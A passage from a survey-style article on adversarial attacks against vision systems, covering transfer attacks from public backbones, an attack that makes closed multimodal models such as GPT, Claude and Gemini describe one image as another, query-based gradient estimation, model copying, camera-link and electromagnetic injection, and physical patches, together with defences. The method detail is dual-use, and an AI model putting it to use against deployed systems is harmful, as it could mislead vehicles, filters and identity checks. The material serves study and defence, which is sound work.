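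*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested Baidu's service more recently, using an Inception v3 surrogate. It also applied a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if the correct label dropped out of the top five. The test used only 60 images, which is too few to show whether the service has become harder to fool.

### Companies that build on public models

Building on someone else's model can make a company easier to attack. In the survey of 271 practitioners, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, which means training them further on their own data. Only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. If the base model is public, the attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate that already shares much of what the target has learned. The questionnaire had no question about whether the base models were public, so the share of companies exposed in this way is unknown.

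*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) described an attack on fine-tuned models that assumes access only to the base model. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 352 models built from 21 public base models. Their "backbone attack" uses PGD to solve this problem:

maximise 1 − cos(B(x + δ), B(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

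B(x) is the list of numbers that the base model produces to describe image x. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The attack makes the base model's description of the altered image as different as possible from its description of the original. Any classifier that relies on those descriptions is then likely to make a mistake, and the attacker doesn't have to know what labels it uses.

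Arakelyan and colleagues found that the backbone attack was nearly as successful as a white-box attack, however the owner had fine-tuned the target. On average, an attacker with the base model's parameters did at least as well as one who knew everything about how the owner had trained the target except the resulting parameters. A company that only fine-tunes a public model therefore gets much less protection from keeping its fine-tuned parameters secret.

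The attacker could also fine-tune a surrogate from the same base model. This worked well when the target's owner had trained only the last layers. It worked much less well when the owner had retrained all the parameters or when the task was specialised, such as distinguishing pet breeds or flower species.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their attack beat a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only 10 queries per image. According to their own review, such methods usually use 1,000 to 100,000. The comparison shows that an attacker limited to very few queries should use the base model, but not that the base model is better than a black-box attack with the usual number of queries.

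### Closed multimodal models

The most recent transfer tests target multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers that the language model can process. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their encoders, but others are public, such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with text.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried to make closed models describe one picture as if it were another. They started with an ordinary source image and a target image, and used five public models as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. The attack then repeats these steps 300 times:

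1. Make five copies of the altered source image with different brightness and colour balance.
2. Run the copies through the surrogates and compare the results with those for the target image, both for the picture as a whole and for groups of similar patches.
3. Change each pixel value by one brightness level in the direction that brings the results closer together, without moving it more than 16 levels from its original value.

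Using several surrogates and varying the colours keeps the perturbation from relying on the quirks of one encoder. In a smaller test, leaving out the brightness and colour changes reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of earlier methods to a related problem, that they relied only on the surrogate's final layer and so fitted the perturbation too closely to that surrogate.

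Jia and colleagues sent the altered images to the commercial models with a request for a short description. GPT-4o then compared each description with the same model's description of the target image, and gave a similarity score. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success. In August 2026 they tested five recent models with 1,000 pairs of images each:

| Model | Success of the strongest earlier attack | Success of the new attack |
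|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

"Strongest" here means the earlier attack with the highest average across the five models, which was 45.2%. The new attack averaged 66.7%.

On six slightly older commercial models, the new attack succeeded 75.0% of the time, but Jia and colleagues had chosen some of its settings by testing them on those same six models, which an attacker who made no queries couldn't do. The result on the five newer models is therefore a better estimate of how well the attack would work against a model it wasn't tuned on.

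Attacks of this kind have improved quickly. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which reached 39.7% on the six older models. Another attack in the comparison reached 0.1%. A company that tested its model against that weaker attack would have concluded that keeping the parameters secret was enough.

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. An attacker may also be able to reuse one perturbation on many pictures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports that one perturbation for each target image worked on 61.7% of new pictures shown to GPT-4o.

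Simple image processing helped only a little. In the smaller test by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of six defences, a program that tries to clean the image, lowered it only to 58.7%.

The measure of success is fairly generous, since a description only has to match the intended main subject and the attacker doesn't control the exact words. A wrong description may also do little harm by itself. But these attackers fooled the target model more than half the time without having its parameters or architecture. For image files that anyone can upload, the secrecy of the parameters is no longer a convincing reason to call the attack impractical.

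### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker who can query the target can do without a surrogate. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss and see how it changes when one input changes slightly. The finite-difference formula turns this into an estimate of the gradient:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only the i-th input changes. Each input requires two queries, one with the value raised and one with it lowered.

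In the four-input classifier, x₁ starts at 0.6, and h is set to 0.01. At 0.61, the classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 60.35%, for a loss of 0.5050. At 0.59, the probability is 59.39% and the loss is 0.5211. Dividing the difference in loss, −0.0161, by 0.02 gives −0.80, the same gradient that the white-box attacker got from the weights. Eight queries would give all four gradient values.

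Critics are right that the naive method is impractical for photographs, because the number of queries grows with the number of input values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. At ten queries a second, a single FGSM step would take more than eight hours, and ten steps of PGD would take about three and a half days.

Better methods change many pixels at once. One common approach picks n random directions u₁ to uₙ and averages the results:

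g ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ uⱼ · [L(x + h·uⱼ) − L(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h

With 50 directions, an estimate takes 100 queries, regardless of image size. It is much rougher than the full calculation, but the attacker only needs a direction that raises the loss.

Other attacks don't use the gradient. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. In the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), it fooled a standard ImageNet network 99.8% of the time with an average of 401 queries. Estimating a single gradient naively takes about 750 times as many. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that the strongest attacks of this type need a few dozen queries, although the number depends on the model and on how large a change the attacker may make.

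All these methods use the scores that the model returns. If it returns only a label, the attacker learns something only when a change to the input flips that label, and most small changes don't. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, label-only attacks take thousands of queries.

The survey in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* also asked how many outputs a third party could obtain over the whole time the model was available. According to the paper, 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries, 15.5% fewer than 100, 4.8% between 100 and 1,000, 7.4% up to 100,000, and 1.1% more than that. Another 15.6% set no limit, and 19.1% didn't answer. The lowest option on the questionnaire was "fewer than 10", so some of the first group may allow a few queries.

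Comparing these limits with the cost of attacking one image gives a rough idea of how many systems each method could reach:

| Method | Queries for one image | Surveyed systems that allow enough |
|---|---|---|
| One naive gradient for a 224 × 224 image | About 301,000 | 16–17% |
| Label-only attack | Thousands | 17–24% |
| Square attack, average in the ImageNet test | 401 | 24–29% |
| Best attacks that use scores | Dozens | 29–44% |

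The table gives ranges because the survey grouped the limits into broad bands. It also assumes that systems return scores when they answer queries, which the questionnaire didn't ask about. Attacking many images takes many times more queries, though an attacker may be able to spread them over several accounts.

According to the paper, research has concentrated on the wrong range of query counts. Of 11 black-box attacks in an earlier review, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few respondents set their limit in that range. Most systems allowed either fewer than 100 queries or as many as the attacker wanted. The paper therefore recommends more work on transfer and on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

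Photographs also require unusually many queries. More than half of the respondents said their models take between 10 and 1,000 inputs. For a model with 100 inputs, even the naive method needs only 200 queries for a full gradient. A fraud detector that uses a few dozen numbers about each payment could therefore take far fewer queries to probe than an image classifier, if it returns scores. However, an attacker can't set numbers like the age of an account as freely as pixels.

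Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others. On a social network that bans users for posting nudity, an attacker may lose an account if the filter flags a test image, but risks almost nothing if the image passes. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises most label-only attacks for treating all queries alike. One earlier attack designed to avoid flagged queries makes about ten million queries in total for every 1,000 that are flagged, and that volume would itself be hard to hide from a site that looks for automated behaviour.

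### Copying the model

An attacker can use queries to train a copy of the target instead of querying it for each image. The attacker sends the target a set of inputs, records its outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. The attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate for any number of white-box attacks without querying the target again.

An attacker can copy a simple model exactly. The four-input classifier has four weights and one constant, so five queries are enough. If all the inputs are zero, it returns a probability of 37.8%. Inverting the logistic formula gives a score of −0.5, which is the constant. If x₁ is 1 and the rest are zero, the probability is 81.8% and the score is 1.5, so the first weight must be 2. Three more queries give the remaining weights.

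A deep network has far too many parameters to recover exactly, so the attacker usually has to settle for a model that behaves similarly. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared its survey with 40 papers on model copying. Five of the methods needed fewer than 100 queries, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000, and 10 needed more. About 35% of respondents let third parties both send queries and see the answers. Only 12.2% of all respondents set a limit between 100 and 100,000 queries, the range most of the methods need, but another 15.6% set no limit, which would allow any of them.

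Copying the model is worthwhile mainly for an attacker with many inputs to disguise. Making a copy with 10,000 queries takes about as many queries as using the Square attack on 25 images, since that attack averages 401 per image. Once the copy is made, the attacker can compute perturbations for more images without querying the target. But those perturbations still have to transfer to the target, whereas a query attack tests each perturbation on the target and stops when one works.

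About one in nine of the respondents who met the conditions for copying a model also gave third parties access to the model itself, so those third parties would not need to copy it.

### Limiting and altering the answers

To stop query attacks, a model's owner can limit the number of queries or reveal less in each answer. A query limit is easy to add, and it would rule out many published attacks for the 15.6% of respondents who currently have none. It would not stop attacks that transfer from a public surrogate, since these may take only one submission.

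Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Suppose the four-input classifier reports whole percentages, and the attacker changes x₂ by 0.01 in each direction. The probability of "stop sign" moves between 59.6% and 60.1%, and both appear as 60%, so x₂ seems to have no effect. With a step of 0.05, the attacker sees 59% and 61%. The estimated gradient is then 0.33 instead of 0.40, but FGSM uses only the sign, which is correct.

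Other defences distort the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor. Any positive factor leaves the top label the same, but the attacker can no longer tell whether the perturbation or the defence changed a score. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also works on the scores, so neither defence addresses label-only or transfer attacks.

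A system can also hide its outputs from outsiders. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents let third parties submit inputs but not see the outputs. Similarly, a passer-by can't see what the software behind a car's camera detects. In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers often can't obtain outputs in practice, and that queries may take too long for a system that works in real time.

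Some proposed changes to pictures require no knowledge of the model except the size of its input. The attacker adds the same mask of light-coloured dots to every picture to imitate raindrops, snow or hail on the camera lens. The changes are visible, but an observer might attribute them to the weather. The mask isn't computed to fool any model, so it is closer to an imitated fault than to an adversarial perturbation.

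Marchisio and colleagues tested the masks on 200 CIFAR-10 images and three networks, and reported success rates between 30% and 82.5%. These rates count every wrong answer, including those the networks would have given without the masks. The most accurate network normally misclassified about 8% of images, and the masks raised that to between 67% and 79.5%, a large effect. Another network normally misclassified about 20%, so its 30% error rate under fake snow was only a small increase. The images were 32 pixels wide, so a single dot covered far more of the scene than it would in a photograph from a modern camera.

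## Altering the data between sensor and model

When a model's input comes from a camera the attacker doesn't control, the attacker must either change what the camera sees or alter the data between the sensor and the model. Critics say that outsiders can't alter the data, and that anyone who could would have no use for a perturbation.

### The route of a camera frame

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, follows a frame from the lens to the model. The image sensor is a grid of elements that measure brightness but not colour. Each element sits under a colour filter, so it typically measures only red, green or blue light. The sensor reads out its rows one after another, converts the voltages into numbers and sends them over a cable. An image signal processor then estimates the missing colours at each position from the neighbouring pixels.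 It may also remove noise, correct the colours and resize the picture before the model receives it.

| Stage | What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | Electrical signals, before they become numbers | A transmitter close to the camera, or access to its power supply |
| Cable or network | Pixel values on their way to the computer | A device on the cable, a transmitter beside it, or control of another device on the same network |
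| Image processor | The colour, noise and size corrections | Control of the software or settings that run them |
| Model's chip and memory | The numbers the model is about to process | Malware with high privileges, or a chip that someone tampered with |

A perturbation must still work after every later processing step. Standard attacks compute a change to a full-colour picture at the model's own resolution, but the cable may carry raw data with only one colour per position. In that case, the attacker needs a pattern that remains effective once the processor has filled in the missing colours and resized the image. USB webcams usually do this processing inside the camera, so their cables carry ordinary pictures, which are easier to perturb.

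Researchers have paid little attention to the link between sensor and model. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues classified, only one involved an attack on the connection between the camera and the processor.

### Whether a perturbation adds anything

The critics' strongest argument applies even if an attacker gets in. To run PGD against a live camera, an attacker needs write access to the data stream and a copy of the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that an attacker with both "might as well just change the prediction directly". The textbook treats keeping outsiders away from the compiled code and the data stream as basic information security, and concludes that research on digital attacks probably addresses a problem that doesn't exist.

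Zhang and colleagues at RAND argued similarly that an intruder who can alter sensor data in a military network can also launch more destructive attacks. Tekgul and Marchal applied the same reasoning to the memory of a game-playing agent.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) argues that computer systems often either let someone write to a file or don't, so an attacker who can slightly change every pixel of an image can also replace the whole image. A limit on the size of the change is then plausible only if something else enforces it, such as a human guard who would notice a larger change.

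Changing the model's output or replacing the image therefore seems easier for the attacker than adding a perturbation. A perturbation is useful only if each alternative is unavailable or worse.

A user trying to get a banned picture past an online service's filter wants the service to misclassify it. The textbook's argument that someone who sends perturbed images to such a service only spoils their own results is therefore weak.

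Defenders of the research can reply that a perturbation is harder to notice. Tekgul and Marchal ruled out swapping video frames or adding random noise because a victim could easily detect either. This matters only if a person or a program checks the pictures, though it could also matter in an accident investigation. If the attacker had changed only the output, an investigator who ran the model again on the stored frame would get the right answer and suspect tampering. If the stored frame contained a perturbation, the model would repeat its mistake, which might look like an ordinary error.

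Another reply is that an intruder who manipulates data subtly can keep their access, whereas one who shuts a system down will probably be found and removed, as Zhang and colleagues note. But an intruder who can reach the output could be just as subtle there, for instance by deleting an occasional detection. Wanting to keep access is therefore a reason for restraint, but not for using perturbations in particular.

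The best reply is that some attackers can reach the sensor's cable but not the computer. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) argue that the operating system running a model is usually well protected, while sensors have to sit out in the open. An attacker who can reach only the cable can't change the prediction directly but can still replace the image sent to the model.

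### A thief who inserts a stop sign

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, show why an attacker might prefer to change the input even with some access to a car's electronics. Their attacker is a thief who wants to stop a moving car safely to steal it or its cargo. A filter protects the network that carries commands to the brakes, and stopping the car safely with those commands takes detailed knowledge of several control units. The thief instead takes over a more exposed device on the network that carries the camera's video and inserts a stop sign or a red light, so that the car's own driver-assistance software brings it to a safe stop.

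Peri and Wool built a tool that alters camera data before it reaches the model, and tested it with the camera link in an experimental Kia Niro. It could insert a whole false frame, a horizontal strip covering less than a tenth of the picture, or just a sign. An ordinary object detector, standing in for the car's software, recognised the inserted signs and lights. Peri and Wool did not try to stop a moving car, and they assumed that the link had no cryptographic protection.

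Changing the input was easier than sending false commands, which counts against the first half of the superfluity argument. But the thief inserted a picture of a stop sign rather than a perturbation, which supports the second half.

Peri and Wool also tried to detect the forgery by looking for irregular timestamps, frame numbers, colours or motion. Their detectors caught naive insertions, but a slightly more careful attacker could evade them. This weakens the argument that attackers need perturbations for stealth.

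Perturbations may be more useful for hiding things. To remove a pedestrian from live video, a forger has to paint a believable background over a moving figure in every frame. A universal perturbation that suppresses detections would avoid that work. Peri and Wool assumed their attacker was too slow to capture a frame, edit it and send it on in time, so their tool edits part of the previous frame instead. The tool might also work for adding a universal perturbation, though they didn't try this.

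### A device on the camera cable

Wu and colleagues connected a small computer between a USB camera and the machine running an object detector. The device adds a fixed perturbation to each picture and passes the result on, while the detector's machine treats the device as a normal camera. The perturbation changes pixel values directly, so it doesn't distort with viewing angle as a printed sticker would.

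An object detector considers thousands of candidate boxes in each picture and discards nearly all of them. In one version of the attack, the program that computes the pattern works on this sum over the candidates:

L(x) = Σᵢ σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the score for box i containing any object, pᵢ is the score for the kind of object, and σ is the logistic function. Increasing L makes the detector report objects that aren't there, and decreasing it makes the detector miss real ones. A second version also penalises large boxes. Wu and colleagues used PGD with steps that shrink over time, so that later steps don't undo earlier ones.

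A universal pattern computed from video of one map in a driving simulator also raised the detector's confidence scores on six other maps with different surroundings, weather and light. The average rise, in log-odds, was 7.1 on the original map and 3.8 to 6.2 on the others. A rise of 7.1 would take a box from 1% confidence to 92%, and a rise of 3.8 would take it to about 31%. With the pattern applied, the detector reported an average of 346 boxes per frame on the original map and between 25 and 100 on the others. A pattern from an earlier attack produced fewer than four boxes per frame on every map.

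The figures come from simulated scenes and a detector whose parameters the attacker knew. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the device but didn't report how often the attack worked through it. They also describe a version that updates the perturbation for every frame. It processed 12.4 frames a second, faster than their video's 10, but it ran on a desktop graphics card, which a small device on a cable wouldn't have.

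The demonstration answers the objection that nobody can inject a perturbation without controlling the computer, but the attack isn't stealthy, because anyone watching the detector's output would notice hundreds of false boxes. Someone who only wanted to blind the detector could cut the camera cable, although the system might respond more safely to a missing camera than to false detections of cars.

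Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, attacked a different kind of camera link, used inside many phones and embedded devices. They injected thin strips of light into the data to attack image classifiers. According to Wu and colleagues, who compare the two attacks, Liu's group chose the strips by a black-box search, which didn't require the model's parameters. The hardware Liu's group used could add only single-colour strips, whereas the USB device can add full-colour patterns.

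To use either device, an attacker must reach the camera and connect something to it. This is a realistic threat to a security camera on an outside wall or a car in a repair shop, but much less so to a camera sealed inside a locked phone. Wu and colleagues also mention that a malicious manufacturer could build the pattern into the camera before selling it.

### Interference without a wire

In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) altered a camera's pictures without connecting anything to it. They used electromagnetic interference to disturb the signals between the image sensor and the processor.

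The attack works because of the sensor's colour filters. In a common arrangement, odd rows alternate blue and green, and even rows alternate green and red. On the hardware that Jiang and colleagues examined, the receiver discards any row that fails the link's check for transmission errors. If row 2 is lost, the processor treats row 3 as row 2 and reads its blue and green values as green and red. Every later row is also off by one. Green values are usually the highest, so reading them as red and blue turns the rest of the picture purple. Losing another row further down corrects the colours below it, which leaves a purple band across the picture.

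Jiang and colleagues produced such bands on eight cameras, including two dashboard cameras, a home security camera and a phone. To test six image-recognition programs, they showed 100 pictures on a monitor in front of each of three cameras and produced one band in the recorded image. They counted an attack as successful if at least one object or face disappeared, appeared or changed into something else.

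| Program | Any success | Something hidden | Something created | Something altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 (objects) | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLO v4 (objects) | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLO v5 (objects) | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (objects) | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |
| Facenet (faces) | 80.4% | 64.7% | 15.7% | – |
| RetinaFace (faces) | 76.3% | 62.1% | 14.3% | – |

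This measure is generous, because a street scene may contain a dozen cars and losing a parked one in the background counts as much as losing the one ahead. Jiang and colleagues also varied the position and width of the bands without computing them to fool a model, so the bands weren't adversarial perturbations. The results are better evidence about how badly detectors handle damaged pictures than about adversarial machine learning.

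In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues simulated the bands on recorded pictures, searched for ones that would hide, create or change a chosen object, and then reproduced examples on a real camera. They give no success rate. An attacker in the field would need to see the camera's pictures, compute the bands in time and synchronise the interference with each frame, which the researchers consider serious obstacles.

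The attack works only at short range. In the laboratory, the maximum distance was between 1.5 and 8.2 centimetres, depending on the camera. A directional antenna increased it to just over 30 centimetres on a bare camera module. The most realistic trial used a small transmitter costing less than $40, attached to the back of a dashboard camera in a car. The transmitter hid, created and changed objects in the recordings, but a dashboard camera doesn't steer the car.

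More recent work combines signal injection with proper optimisation. *CamPI*, a 2026 conference paper, injects stripes through the camera's power supply and optimises them against a model using a simulation of the camera. The stripes are adversarial perturbations in the full sense, and nothing in the scene reveals them.

### Perturbations inside the AI chip

*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the chip that runs the model. The attacker stores a universal perturbation in the device and combines it with every image just before the network's first layer.

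That layer usually performs a convolution, which slides a small set of weights F across the picture and adds up the weighted pixel values. Convolution is linear, so for a picture x and a pattern v

F ∗ (x + v) = F ∗ x + F ∗ v

For example, two pixels might have values 0.6 and 0.4 and weights 2 and −1, and a pattern might change the values by −0.1 and +0.1. Adding the pattern first gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Processing the picture and the pattern separately gives 0.8 and −0.3, which also add up to 0.5. The chip can therefore produce the effect of a perturbed picture without storing one. This doubles the arithmetic in the first layer, but a chip built for such arithmetic can do it quickly.

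Sadi and colleagues found that a single pattern, limited to 5% of the pictures' maximum brightness, changed the labels of 84.2% to 90.8% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures on four networks. They measured these rates in ordinary software and demonstrated the chip attack only in simulation. They assumed that the attacker had already installed malware or had the highest level of access to the machine.

With that much access, the argument that the attack is superfluous is hard to answer. Sadi and colleagues stress that their attack evades detectors that check images at the source, because the camera's image stays clean, but it would also stay clean if the attacker changed the model's output instead. The attack makes more sense for someone who tampers with chips before sale and doesn't know which model a customer will run. That attacker can't plan which outputs to change, but can store a pattern that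 works on many image classifiers.

### When the attacker owns the camera

In a remote identity check, such as one for opening a bank account, the applicant films their face and an identity document with their own phone, and the company's server decides whether the two match. This reverses the usual situation, because the applicant controls the camera, the phone and the app, but not the server. An attacker in that position has full access to the input but none to the output.

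Specialists distinguish between presentation attacks, in which the attacker holds a photograph, screen or mask in front of the camera, and injection attacks, in which software on the phone or computer replaces the camera's video with a file. The software often does this through a "virtual camera" that the app treats as a real one. The file doesn't pass through the camera's lens, so it shows none of the glare or moiré patterns that reveal a filmed screen.

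The fraudsters who deceived the Chinese tax office's face check used an injection attack. According to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, they added effects such as blinking to their forged video and fed it in through a virtual camera.

Official bodies now treat injection as a separate threat. The US government's digital identity guidelines, which NIST revised in 2025 as SP 800-63-4, call for measures against injected and forged media, including checks that the pictures come from a genuine camera. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, on detecting injected biometric data and testing products designed to detect it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covers injected deepfakes in its guidance on remote identity proofing.

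The attacks that concern these bodies mostly use replayed or forged video, not perturbations. An attacker could in principle film their own face and perturb the video until the model mistook them for the victim, but a human reviewer might notice that the face looked nothing like the one on the identity document. A deepfake can fool both the model and the reviewer, and making one takes little more than photographs of the victim. Perturbations could still have a narrower use in helping a forger get past deepfake-detection software.

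Identity checks are a counterexample to the claim that attackers can't alter data between sensor and model. They also support the argument that an attacker who can do this can usually inject something simpler than a perturbation.

### Authenticated links and what they leave open

Camera links often carry checksums, short numbers computed from the data that reveal accidental errors. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the data and compute a new one. Authentication adds a secret key k, which only the sensor and the receiver know. For each frame x, the sensor sends a tag

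t = MAC(k, n, x)

where MAC is a message authentication code and n is the frame's number. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the frame if the two differ. Without the key, an attacker has almost no chance of producing the right tag, and the frame number prevents them from replaying old video. Changing one pixel by one brightness level invalidates the tag as surely as replacing the whole picture, so a small perturbation gains nothing from being small.

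The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind a widely used camera link, has developed a common security framework for it. According to Embedded Computing Design's *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements*, the framework protects the image data at the source, before adding the functions that guard against accidental faults. Such authentication should stop the devices of Wu's and Liu's groups, and the thief with the stop sign, unless the attacker gets the key.

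Peri and Wool designed a defence for existing cameras, which may have no room for a key. The receiver commands the camera to change the width of every frame by a few pixels, at random. Pixels travel row by row in one sequence, so if an insert is prepared for the wrong width, each row is shifted further sideways than the last. With an error of 6 pixels per row, the bottom of a sign 50 rows high is displaced by about 300 pixels, and the detector no longer recognises the sign. In their tests, the best attack had a 0.2% chance of keeping a stop sign visible for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds. The defence relies on the attacker being too slow to read the current frame's width and adjust the insert. A device wired into the cable might be fast enough, because it receives each frame before passing it on.

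Authentication protects data only while it crosses the link. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, interfered with the sensor while its signals were still voltages. The sensor then digitises the false picture, so an authenticated camera would attach a valid tag to it. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) reports that no effective defence against such interference exists yet, though the paper itself proposes a detector. Better shielding, which Jiang and colleagues recommend for the link, would help against it.

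A receiver that checks tags would detect the rows lost to interference with the cable. GlitchHiker could then no longer put purple bands into accepted frames, but it could still make the receiver reject one frame after another, leaving the system without camera images.

Authentication also does not stop malware that alters the picture after the receiver has checked it. A manufacturer who builds a perturbation into a camera can give that camera a valid key. In an identity check, requiring a tag from the phone's camera would expose a virtual camera, but the attacker could go back to holding a screen in front of the real one. If someone sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign, the sensor records it accurately and the tag is valid.

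## Altering the scene, the light or the lens

An attacker who can't reach the data between sensor and model can still change what the sensor records. For example, they can put a printed sticker on a stop sign without attaching a device to the camera's cable. They can also spend days computing the sticker's pattern before putting it up. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues point out that such an attacker "does not have to construct a perturbation in real-time".

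In exchange, the attacker loses control over the exact numbers that reach the model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists what can go wrong with a pattern on a road sign. The sign grows and tilts in the picture as the car approaches, and the light changes. The attacker can't alter the background, and printers can't reproduce every colour. A change of one or two brightness levels, which is enough to fool a model digitally, may be too faint for the camera to pick up. Physical perturbations are therefore usually visible, and the attacker has to hope people take them for graffiti, dirt or art.

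### Computing a pattern that survives

Universal perturbations don't solve this problem by themselves, because each part of the pattern still has to land on the right pixels. In preliminary experiments, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found that universal perturbations did not reliably survive changes such as rotation. They developed expectation over transformation, the method that researchers later used to defeat random resizing and padding. It solves this problem:

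maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′

Here x is the original object or image, x′ is the altered one and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. A transformation t might rotate the object, dim the light or add camera noise, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. The distance d measures how different the two versions look after the same transformation, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping that difference small.

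A shift of one pixel can reverse the effect of an attack on the four-input classifier. Suppose the attacker covers the stop sign with a strip of four stickers, one for each input. Half the time the strip appears in place. The other half, it appears one pixel to the left, so the first sticker misses the sign and the last input stays uncovered. The FGSM pattern (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.4 when the strip is in place. When the strip is shifted, the same pattern raises the score to 1.0, so the classifier is more confident in the stop sign than it was without the stickers.

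Expectation over transformation averages the effect of each sticker over both positions. The unaltered score is the same in both, so they count equally in the first step:

| Sticker | Effect on the score, in place | Effect on the score, slipped | Average | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | 0 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Second | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Third | +3 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Fourth | −2 | +3 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

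All the averages are positive, so the attacker darkens every sticker. The score falls to 0.2 when the strip is in place and to 0 when it slips. A second step lowers the scores to 0 and −0.4, and darkening the stickers very slightly more makes the classifier wrong in both positions. This takes a change of just over 0.2 per input, while a pattern for one known position needs just over 0.05. Athalye and colleagues observed the same trade-off on real images, where a wider range of conditions required a larger perturbation.

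For a solid object, they computed the colours of its surface. At each step, their program rendered 40 views of the object with different positions, distances and lighting, ran the network on each, and averaged the loss. It then backpropagated through both the network and the renderer, and adjusted the colours. Backpropagating through the renderer is easy here because, for any fixed view, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours of points on the surface. To save time, the program could reuse up to 80% of the views in the next step.

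### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Kurakin and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier through a phone's camera, but they photographed it from more or less straight ahead. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), objected that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They printed stop signs on A4 paper, altered with three standard attacks, and photographed them from two distances. YOLO, a widely used object detector, then had to find the signs:

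| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| FGSM in 20 smaller steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack | 34% | 33% |

The stronger attacks roughly halved the detection rate close up and had no effect from further away, even though FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 51 brightness levels. Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over several frames.

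The detector also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which weakens the result at that distance. Lu and colleagues also tried coarser perturbations, computed against a road-sign classifier. Those made with FGSM cut YOLO's detection rate at 1.5 metres from 30% to 7%. That test used only 30 images, so the difference is about seven signs, but it suggests that distance mainly removes fine patterns. None of the attacks was designed to allow for distance.

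Lu and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests. They asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, and wrote that if no one could, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

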